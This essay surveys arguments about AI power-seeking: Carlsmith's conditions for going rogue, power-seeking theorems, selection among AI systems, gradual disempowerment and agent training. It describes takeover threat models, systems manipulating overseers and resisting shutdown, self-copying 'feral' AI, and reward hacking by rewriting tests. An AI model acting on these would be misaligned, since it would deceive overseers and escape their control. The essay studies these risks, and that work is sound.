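
Grace's strongest objection concerns the meaning of "goal-directed". A system satisfies the first premise if it brings about certain outcomes fairly reliably, but the case for conflict relies on a system that always does whatever maximises one utility function. Such a system has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which could mean every resource in the universe, so a wide range of goals would be deadly. A system that merely tends towards an outcome may pass up most of the opportunities to bring it about.

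No physical system can calculate the best action in every situation, so Grace calls all real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents", including humans. They range from a thermostat to a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Near the weaker end of this range, she imagines a robot that acts only on reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough of these rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it would not look for new ways to tidy, and unless a rule happened to make it think about self-improvement, nothing would push it to become more consistent.

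Systems that plan might also stop well short of maximising. Grace describes an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts demand and plans strategy, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers built it for a different pattern of behaviour. Buyers may prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. AI Impacts similarly argues that ordinary horses are probably worth more than horses that zealously optimised for something would be.

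This objection shows that the argument from competence relied on the coherence argument's claim that pressure towards coherence would turn weakly goal-directed systems into zealous ones. Without that pressure, we need some other reason to expect the change.

Grace also doubts that a system trying to become coherent would always succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas but now values bananas, oranges and pears equally.

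But the objection doesn't show that the systems developers build will be weak. When Grace wrote in 2022, she thought demand might remain mostly for systems that transform inputs without pursuing goals. She also concedes that humans, though far from perfect maximisers, resemble them enough to be alarming. So a system could be dangerous well before it satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though how long before is an open question.

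### How much consistency is enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report put probabilities on a similar argument, later set out what an AI would need in order to seek power deliberately. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) concentrates on attempts to take over the world. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, extends the conditions to any "rogue" behaviour, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in ways that people did not intend. The system must:

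- be able to search for plans, choose between them and execute them;
- act on a plan in the case at hand, which a language model might not do even if it is able to plan;
- carry the plan through, without abandoning it for some other priority;
- consider a plan that involves going rogue, as a person sent to fetch coffee normally doesn't;
- care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world;
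- care about it over a long enough period to gain power and use it, which rules out a system that only cares about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes.

Even then, going rogue must be the better choice overall by the system's own standards.

Carlsmith calls carrying the plan through "adequate execution coherence", and gives the example of a person who lacks it because they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. It requires much less than the axioms do. A person with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album could still plan and carry out a bank robbery, and so could someone who would lose three cents trading fruit in a circle. An AI's inconsistency protects us only if it disrupts the particular plan.

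How consistent a system needs to be therefore depends on its plan. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each day of dropping its plan for good. It has about a 74% chance of sticking to the plan for thirty days, but only about a 3% chance of doing so for a year. A system that returns to its plan after a lapse would be more likely to complete it.

These conditions limit how reassuring Grace's examples are. Her reflex robot is safe because it does not plan. The Walmart system does plan, and can probably carry out its plans, so it is safe only if it either never considers a rogue plan or rejects any it considers. Carlsmith expects developers to aim for most of the planning abilities on his list, because useful assistants need them. He is less sure about long time horizons, and sees no strong commercial argument for systems that care about an unlimited future.

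Carlsmith assesses whether going rogue is worthwhile for a system by comparing its best rogue option with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of failing and a life on the run if she succeeds. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how happy she is in her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

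Carlsmith assumes coherence here as a simplification. He treats the system as weighing its options by something like expected value, but says it is far from obvious that real systems will do so. His comparison can still be made without complete preferences, but it then predicts less. If a system has a preferential gap between going rogue and behaving well, it might do either, and we can't predict which from its preferences.

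### Bounded and unbounded goals

A goal is bounded if some achievable amount of success would satisfy it, and unbounded if more is always better. A takeover attempt is a gamble, and an AI with a bounded goal would find very different gambles attractive than an AI with an unbounded one.

One example of the bounded case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip. Its utility is 1 if a paperclip exists at the end and 0 if none does. If it has made a paperclip and is 99.9% sure that it succeeded, stopping there gives it an expected utility of 0.999. Taking over the world would let it check its work repeatedly and make spares, but this could raise its expected utility to 1 at most. If a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, as Carlsmith supposes, the attempt's expected utility is at most 0.99, so the AI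 doesn't try. It would need a better than 99.9% chance of success to make the attempt.

For the unbounded case, suppose the system's utility equals the number of paperclips it makes. It could make a billion peacefully or a trillion after a takeover, but a failed attempt would leave it with none. An attempt with probability of success *p* has an expected utility of *p* × 1 trillion. This exceeds a billion whenever *p* is above 0.1%, so the system would attempt a takeover even with a chance of success just over that.

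The second result depends heavily on consistency, because the system has to weigh a tiny chance of a trillion paperclips in strict proportion to its probability. People who take the certain $1 million in Allais's gambles might well choose the certain billion paperclips, and a system with the same preference for certainty would too. An expected utility maximiser that cared much less about each additional paperclip would also choose the certain billion. An unbounded goal is most dangerous in a system that maximises consistently and whose desire for more never diminishes.

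The result also depends on what the system could get by trading. If trade could get it 900 billion paperclips, a takeover would be worth attempting only if the chance of success were above 90%. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay argued that an AI could sell its labour and buy what it wanted, while a war would bring heavy losses and might end in its destruction. Another replied that an AI might take control without a war, by persuading people or by lobbying for laws that ruin them. The system would then lose less by attempting a takeover, but it would still have to compare that option with trading.

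Most systems will have more than one motive. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a single paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. A month-long campaign to conquer the world might make the paperclip slightly more certain, but it would ruin that week. Grace similarly says that controlling the universe would help her have a good romance if it took no effort, but it would take so much that the idea is laughable.

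Carlsmith argues that the classic case for danger avoids these trade-offs by assuming that some AI is so capable that it could take over very easily, with almost no chance of failure and in many different ways. Under that assumption, even the single-paperclip system is dangerous, because the risk of failure may be smaller than its remaining doubt about the paperclip. A system that dislikes lying or killing could look for a method that it doesn't count as either. The AI would also need less consistency, since an easy takeover presumably wouldn't require years of steady effort.

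Carlsmith thinks it is disturbingly plausible that some system would have such an advantage if AI progress is extremely fast, but not obvious, because the first superintelligent system would face other advanced AIs, including earlier ones that its own developers use to monitor it. He is more worried about a broader condition he calls global vulnerability, in which humanity keeps control only because AI systems choose not to seize it or because people succeed in restricting what the systems can do. Several AIs could then disempower humanity by working together or by acting independently.

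### Proving instrumental convergence another way

All of this assumes that power is useful for most goals. In 2012 Bostrom stated instrumental convergence as the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad objects to the step from what would help agents to what they will probably pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The case for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

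The word "power" similarly covers both being well prepared and controlling the resources that people depend on. In *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing argue that agents with distant goals will want to be ready for surprises. A chess player tries to control the centre of the board, and a traveller carries taxi money in case the bus breaks down. But an agent can be well prepared without controlling the resources that people depend on. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming President of the United States.

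Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They assume the system has goals, which they distinguish from having a utility function.

Other researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and his co-authors, including the Rohin Shah of the twitching robot. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the largest discounted total. In Thorstad's presentation, the power of a state *s* is:

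Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the largest total the agent can earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The proofs work by counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so a patient agent will enter the room in those four.

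Turner and colleagues generalise this to any choice where the futures on one side include a relabelled copy of the futures on the other, provided the agent can reach each side's states only by choosing that side. For any reward function, at least as many ways of swapping the rewards between states favour the side with more options as favour the other.

Seeking power can be a detour, so the result is not true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, the move to the more powerful state (3/4 against 2/3 by its measure) has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, while the other move has 2/3.

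The agent in these theorems is an expected utility maximiser that adds up discounted rewards over time, so the theorems still assume coherence. They describe what coherent agents would tend to do, but give no reason to think that advanced AI will be coherent.

A later result, from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), does not need that assumption. It requires only that a system be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect its choices from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It maximises nothing, yet five of its six settings lead to B. The result does not cover a procedure that chooses A whatever its setting, because such a procedure is not retargetable.

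This is the nearest thing to a proof of instrumental convergence that doesn't rely on coherence. It describes where most settings lead, but the danger depends on which settings training will produce.

Thorstad directs his criticism at the earlier theorems, though he expects much of it to apply to their successors. He argues first that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent might want to keep running to save the whales, for example. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, argues that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

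Thorstad also replaces the example's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which nobody believes. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, we can no longer infer much from shutdown being one state and survival being many. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on what we count as a state, much as the coherence argument's conclusion depended on what we counted as an option.

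His last and most important criticism is that counting the possible arrangements of someone's values doesn't show which are likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways to rearrange his values into criminal ones. That doesn't make it likely that he would have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either. The criticism applies equally to retargetable systems, since training could reliably find a safe setting even if most settings are dangerous. Whether it will is still an open question, and counting the settings can't answer it.

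The philosopher Christian Tarsney nevertheless thinks that the idea of convergence contains some truth. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time and lets them have any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes. But Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption, and says in a note that he is sceptical of the argument that agents must do so to avoid sure losses. His results therefore also assume coherence, but he does not claim that the coherence argument supports it.

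Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. No outcome is more likely than any other to get a high utility, no utility function is excluded in advance, and there is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. He measures power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the range in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because a dead agent is left with one lottery, which a living agent could normally get by doing nothing.

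The stronger result may not need complete preferences. If an agent with preferential gaps rolls a die to pick its utility function, it will choose the position that expands its range in every direction whatever it rolls, unless the function ranks all outcomes equally. The agent still has to maximise that function consistently after the roll.

Few real choices are so simple, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With three outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

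- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and has a 1/2 chance of each of the others.
- In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5 and has a 1/5 chance of each of the others.

An agent that is happy with any outcome but one will choose the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes will choose the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. To predict the choice, we have to know something about what the agent wants.

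One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each of them therefore has complete power over the order. Power causes conflict when agents want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney's results are most predictive for agents that could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected utility maximiser would be tempted by that, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Carlsmith found the same extreme competence in the classic argument. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want, we can predict little from convergence about what an AI will do until we know more about its goals.

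## Danger from selection among AI systems

A trait can spread through a population even if nobody wants it to. If some AI systems gain more resources, users or copies than others, and later systems resemble the successful ones, the traits that helped them succeed will become more common. The argument from selection is that this process will favour either AI systems that seek power or ways of running society that need humans less.

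In the best-known version of this argument, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that deceive people, gain influence and are hard to switch off. Even if some developers build systems that care about people, he says, others will build less scrupulous systems that will outcompete these.

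The philosopher Maarten Boudry is one of the argument's main critics, but he takes it more seriously than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he points out that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in software as well as in living things.

### The three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that together produce natural selection. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all of them:

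- Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies will adapt AI systems to their own purposes and place different restrictions on them. One company may tell its system never to break the law, while another tells it only not to get caught.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers often build a new system by modifying an old one. Even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before.
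- Differential success, which Hendrycks calls differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others, and competitors imitate the popular ones.

The companies that deploy AI also meet the conditions. They differ in how much they delegate to it, their managers copy the methods of successful rivals, and those that lose money shrink or close. A way of using AI can therefore spread even if the AI itself never changes.

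Hendrycks expects useful systems to spread, but also systems that only appear useful, that make their owners reluctant to switch them off, or that gain influence over their users. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by their rivals. The behaviour spreads because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and the lions don't need to understand this for it to happen.

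### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose companies run 1,000 AI agents. A hundred of them are inconvenient to switch off because other software has come to rely on them, and the other 900 are easy. In each round, companies keep 95% of the inconvenient agents and 90% of the easy ones, then fill the vacancies with copies of the remaining agents, in proportion to how many of each type are left.

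After one round, 95 stubborn agents and 810 easy ones survive. The stubborn agents' share rises from 10% to 10.5%, which nobody would notice. But each round multiplies the ratio of stubborn to easy agents by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. The stubborn share reaches 16% after ten rounds, 25% after 20, 49% after 40 and 89% after 80, even though no agent in the example wants to survive.

Hendrycks bases his general argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one round to the next:

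Change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

In the example, *z* is 1 for a stubborn agent and 0 for an easy one. An agent's *w* is the chance that its company keeps it, and *w̄* is the average *w*. Δ*z* is any change in the trait during copying, and E is the average over all agents. The covariance in the first term is positive when companies are more likely to keep agents with the trait. In the first round this term is 0.0045/0.905, which is the rise of half a percentage point.

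The second term is zero as long as the copies are exact, but developers can change it. If they find five of the 95 surviving stubborn agents and retrain them before copying begins, the stubborn share becomes 90 out of 905, just under 10%. If they retrain the same proportion in every round, the trait will slowly decline. So Lewontin's conditions imply that some selection will occur, but not that harmful traits will spread.

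The speed of selection depends on how long each round lasts. Eighty rounds take 80 years if companies replace their agents annually, but less than three months if they replace them daily. Hendrycks expects rounds to become extremely short once AI systems design their own successors, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. At present, selection can probably act much faster on instructions and settings, which are easy to copy, than on the underlying models, which are expensive to train.

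### Selection for needing humans less

Competition might favour other things besides power-seeking machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take it.

Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people, though imperfectly. This is partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies have to pay workers, who then have money to spend on what they want.

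If AI systems can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, each company has a reason to replace its staff. Companies that keep close human supervision will be slower and may lose customers to companies that don't. Most income then no longer goes to workers, who lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies rather than on its citizens has less reason to listen to those citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

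Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich through investments or state payments but gradually lose their say in economic decisions. In the more extreme one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Both outcomes count as catastrophe if the loss of control is permanent, and the extreme one could end in extinction.

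This argument applies even if no AI system wants power and each does exactly what its owner asks. Making individual systems obedient would therefore not solve the problem, and could speed it up, because companies are more willing to hand work to machines they trust.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from losing jobs to losing control. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost all its activity to running AI systems. But somebody has to pay for that activity, and if people still own the companies, they can demand that the profits go to things people want. For the economy to reach that extreme, AI systems or institutions beyond human control would have to hold most of the wealth, or people would have to be unable to direct what they own. Kulveit and colleagues do expect supervision to fail because AI work will be too fast, large and complex for people to follow.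 That is plausible, but competition between companies doesn't establish it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. If mass unemployment caused political turmoil, governments might restrict AI long before machines had replaced everybody. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that every country fears falling behind its rivals, so the outcome depends on how well governments can coordinate.

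AI could also cause catastrophe without any goals of its own if people supplied them. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is brilliant at hacking and propaganda but never plans beyond its current task. Officials would choose the targets, decide when to act and work out how to avoid detection. The Stuxnet program sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges in this way, without any goals of its own. A small group with far better tools might permanently disempower everyone else, and governments that refused to use such tools might lose out to those that did.

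Even if the officials and the machine together form a goal-directed agent, no theorem about the machine's preferences would let us predict what the pair will do. This danger is limited partly because people can direct only so many systems at once, and their communications may expose them.

### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich say they think Hendrycks confuses blind selection with selective breeding. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness because animals that look after themselves are more likely to survive and reproduce, whereas the result of breeding depends on what the breeder wants.

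So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is selected for usefulness, which should make it submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. Even *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which takes the prospect of AI evolution seriously, accepts that people will at first decide which lines of AI get computing power.

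Competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers care about safety, regulators demand it, and accidents are expensive. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

AI systems may face a harsher penalty, because many copies share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection when a single failure can affect many copies at once. In the example of the stubborn agents, a scandal might lead companies to discard half of them. If the chance of this is more than about 8% per round, the losses will on average cancel the agents' advantage.

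These are good reasons to doubt that competition will produce power-seeking AI systems by default, but they depend on buyers noticing dangerous traits and caring about them. An airline passenger wants to avoid a crash, but a company that replaces its staff with AI gets the savings while most of the loss of human influence falls on other people. Buyers therefore have little reason to select against gradual disempowerment, however carefully they choose.

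Buyers can also overlook a trait because they are paying for something else. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested this with groups of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems. All the agents used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using rewritten versions of the most profitable survivors' instructions.

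In one market, agents paid a unit for each token, or piece of text, they produced. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. Over 25 rounds, average use fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The instructions that survived were to stay silent and show no working. In another market, agents paid nothing for tokens but were fined for wrong answers, and accuracy rose to 94%.

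Nobody told the agents how the market worked or how well they were doing, so they couldn't have been scheming. Accuracy fell because language models tend to be less accurate when they write out less of their reasoning. The experiment clearly shows selection changing a trait that was not itself rewarded or penalized. But the agents lost accuracy rather than escaping human control, and most real customers would eventually notice that 90% of their answers were wrong. The market that penalized mistakes also supports Boudry and Friederich's point that results depend on what buyers reward.

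The experiment also helps with a dispute over whether a selfish system might hide its motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this idea threatens to be circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to want to hide anything. But a system need not hide anything deliberately. If buyers can't tell good work from work that only looks good, they will copy the systems that produce either. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

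People could also lose control over which AI systems reproduce. In a paper described in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines which systems spread. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral" by copying themselves and competing without human supervision, but they disagree with Müller and colleagues about how close we are to that. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they accept that this ability did not come from evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a deployment has become capable of evolving.

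Even AI systems that controlled their own reproduction might not undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems would plan their successors, much as human engineers do. Such systems might start from scratch or borrow features from unrelated systems, which would disrupt the slow accumulation of small advantages. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that no designer can escape selection, because whichever code ends up existing in more copies has been selected for. This is true, but it leaves open whether selection or design will have more influence on what the code does.

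### Whether selection assumes coherence

An argument from selection can easily reintroduce the coherence argument by adding that exploitable systems lose money and that systems which lose money disappear, leaving only expected utility maximisers. Grace's suggestion that inconsistent systems lose out to more consistent competitors relies on the same selection pressure, although she claims only a tendency.

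The strong version fails for the same reason as the original theorem. An agent with preferential gaps need not suffer losses that would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Competition also removes only systems that somebody exploits. For example, a system with circular preferences about fruit won't be eliminated for them if nobody offers to trade fruit with it.

A market that charges for computation, like the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, could even favour less coherent agents, because removing an inconsistency can cost more than it saves. However, their experiment did not measure coherence.

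Hendrycks's basic argument doesn't have this problem. He is describing traits that spread through a population, and a trait can spread among individuals with inconsistent preferences, as it does among animals. The stubborn agents in the numerical example might have no preferences at all. His remark that evolution can make AI systems behave "as though" they intend to maximise their fitness sounds like expected utility maximisation, but it too is about how traits spread.

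In Hendrycks's more alarming scenario, AI systems manipulate their overseers and work their way into power grids and financial systems so that nobody can switch them off. To do this deliberately, a system would also need goals and enough consistency to meet Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking. Hendrycks relies partly on instrumental convergence to explain why many systems would preserve themselves.

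Gradual disempowerment requires even less consistency from AI systems. They must be reliable enough for companies to prefer them to people, and a company would soon replace a purchasing system that any supplier could trick. But the people who do that work now also have inconsistent preferences and sometimes fall for tricks. To take their jobs, an AI system only has to do the work better or more cheaply.

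## Danger from training systems to act as agents

Selection can spread traits that nobody chose, but developers also train AI systems to pursue goals on purpose. An AI agent, as companies use the term, is a system that takes on a task and works through it by itself, for example by writing code, running it and searching for information. The argument from training has four steps:

1. Developers will train systems to pursue goals over long and varied tasks.
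2. Some of these systems will acquire aims that their developers did not intend.
3. Some will be capable enough, and will keep their aims for long enough, to seek power over people.
4. People will fail to correct them in time.

### Why developers build agents

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives three reasons to expect AI that pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans, using a model of the world. He set out to avoid relying on utility functions, so his reasons concern what people want from AI and how they make it.

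He gives the most weight to usefulness. Selling a product, running a series of experiments and winning an election all require choosing actions for their likely results, often in situations too new for trial and error. A system that can't do this is of limited use to its owner. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

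The available techniques might also lead developers to build planners for jobs that don't need them. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables. Buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables, but manufacturers would still have an incentive to make flammable ones. Similarly, the cheapest approach might be to train a general planner that learns new jobs quickly and adapt it to each one, because most jobs may offer too little data to train a separate system.

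A system could also learn to plan as it becomes more sophisticated, even if nobody trains it to. A company might train a system only to predict text, and the system might start planning internally because planning improves its predictions. The company might not be able to tell. Several systems that don't plan could also behave like an agent once somebody connects them.

Carlsmith has doubts about all this. Translating a document or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require plans about the wider world, and perhaps most valuable work is similar. Fear of dangerous agents could also push developers towards other designs. And people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task needs. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected them to need it.

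Dividing work among several systems could also reduce the need for agents. To automate a chief executive's long-term planning, a company could use one system to propose plans, another to predict earnings, a third to predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to split the plan into tasks. None would be trying to maximise earnings, but Carlsmith points out that the whole arrangement would still plan strategically. People could do some of the steps as a check on the rest, though the company would be tempted to replace them if they slowed it down.

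One of his doubts is less convincing now. In 2021 he could say that existing systems either didn't plan or didn't understand their strategic situation, and that this might indicate what kinds of systems would sell. Leading developers now train and sell agents that plan and carry out long programming jobs.

Rohin Shah, who gave the example of the twitching robot, still thinks people have reasons to build systems with goals, because people want AI to help them achieve their own goals and a system that pursues goals may be an efficient way to get that help. If goals come from what people choose to build, anyone who fears goal-directed systems can look for alternatives and try to persuade other researchers to use them. Designing around goals would be futile if intelligence guaranteed them, as the coherence argument claims. The alternatives in Shah (2019), *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*,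 include systems that accept correction and collections of specialised services.

### How training on long tasks rewards persistence

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, without showing it the right answer. On a long task, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer sets a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and has the system attempt it many times.
2. In each attempt, the system takes a long series of actions. It might read a file, change a line, run the program and read the error message. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
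3. A grader, often another program, scores the result.
4. An algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely, and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.
5. The developer repeats this with many other tasks.

Training that rewards success can make a system more persistent even if nobody rewards persistence directly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each try at a step works 90% of the time. A system that gives up when a step fails completes the task in about 12% of attempts. A system that tries each failed step once more completes it in about 82%. If the system persists in only a tenth of its attempts at first, those attempts still supply about 43% of the successes, so training will make persistence more common. On a task with only one step, they would supply 11%. Training on long tasks therefore favors persistence much more strongly than training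 on short ones.

Planning helps for the same reason. When a system starts an attempt by working out which changes depend on others, it will hit fewer dead ends and more often reach a result that scores.

The same process can reinforce behaviour that developers don't want. If the grader checks only whether a program passes certain tests, a system can score as well by rewriting the tests as by fixing the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking. A system that learns to do this has learned to pursue something its developers didn't intend, and may pursue it as persistently as it would have pursued what they did intend.

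But training need not give a system a single consistent set of goals. The system might learn to pass tests when it writes code and to please customers when it answers complaints. If no training task involves both aims, a conflict between them won't lower its score. Different motives could also earn the same score on one task. A system might care about a working program, care about the grade, or merely have a collection of good habits. And if the score doesn't depend on what happens after an attempt ends, training gives the system no direct reason to care about what happens then. Carlsmith's account allows for this, since he doesn't assume that a planner's objectives are long-term or the same in all circumstances.

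Training puts some pressure on agents to be consistent within a task. An agent that changes its aim halfway through a month's work will probably fail, so training on month-long projects should favour aims that last a month. This resembles the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes, but it acts only on inconsistencies that lower the score.

Reinforcement learning also works better in some fields than in others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Nobody can train an agent on thousands of graded attempts to take over a country, so any skill at that would have to carry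 over from training on other tasks.

### Measuring longer tasks

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times human experts on tasks that mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

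METR estimates this by fitting a logistic curve to each system's results. We can write the curve as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a system with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

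METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task. Because the long tasks require this continuity, METR's results are some evidence that agents can carry a plan through, which is one of Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking.

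According to Newsroom America, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is doubling every four months. By May 2026 the best systems had exceeded the test's range, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It released an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America adds that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

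METR itself warns against several misreadings of its numbers:

- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.
- The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who already knew it might need much less time.
- The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.
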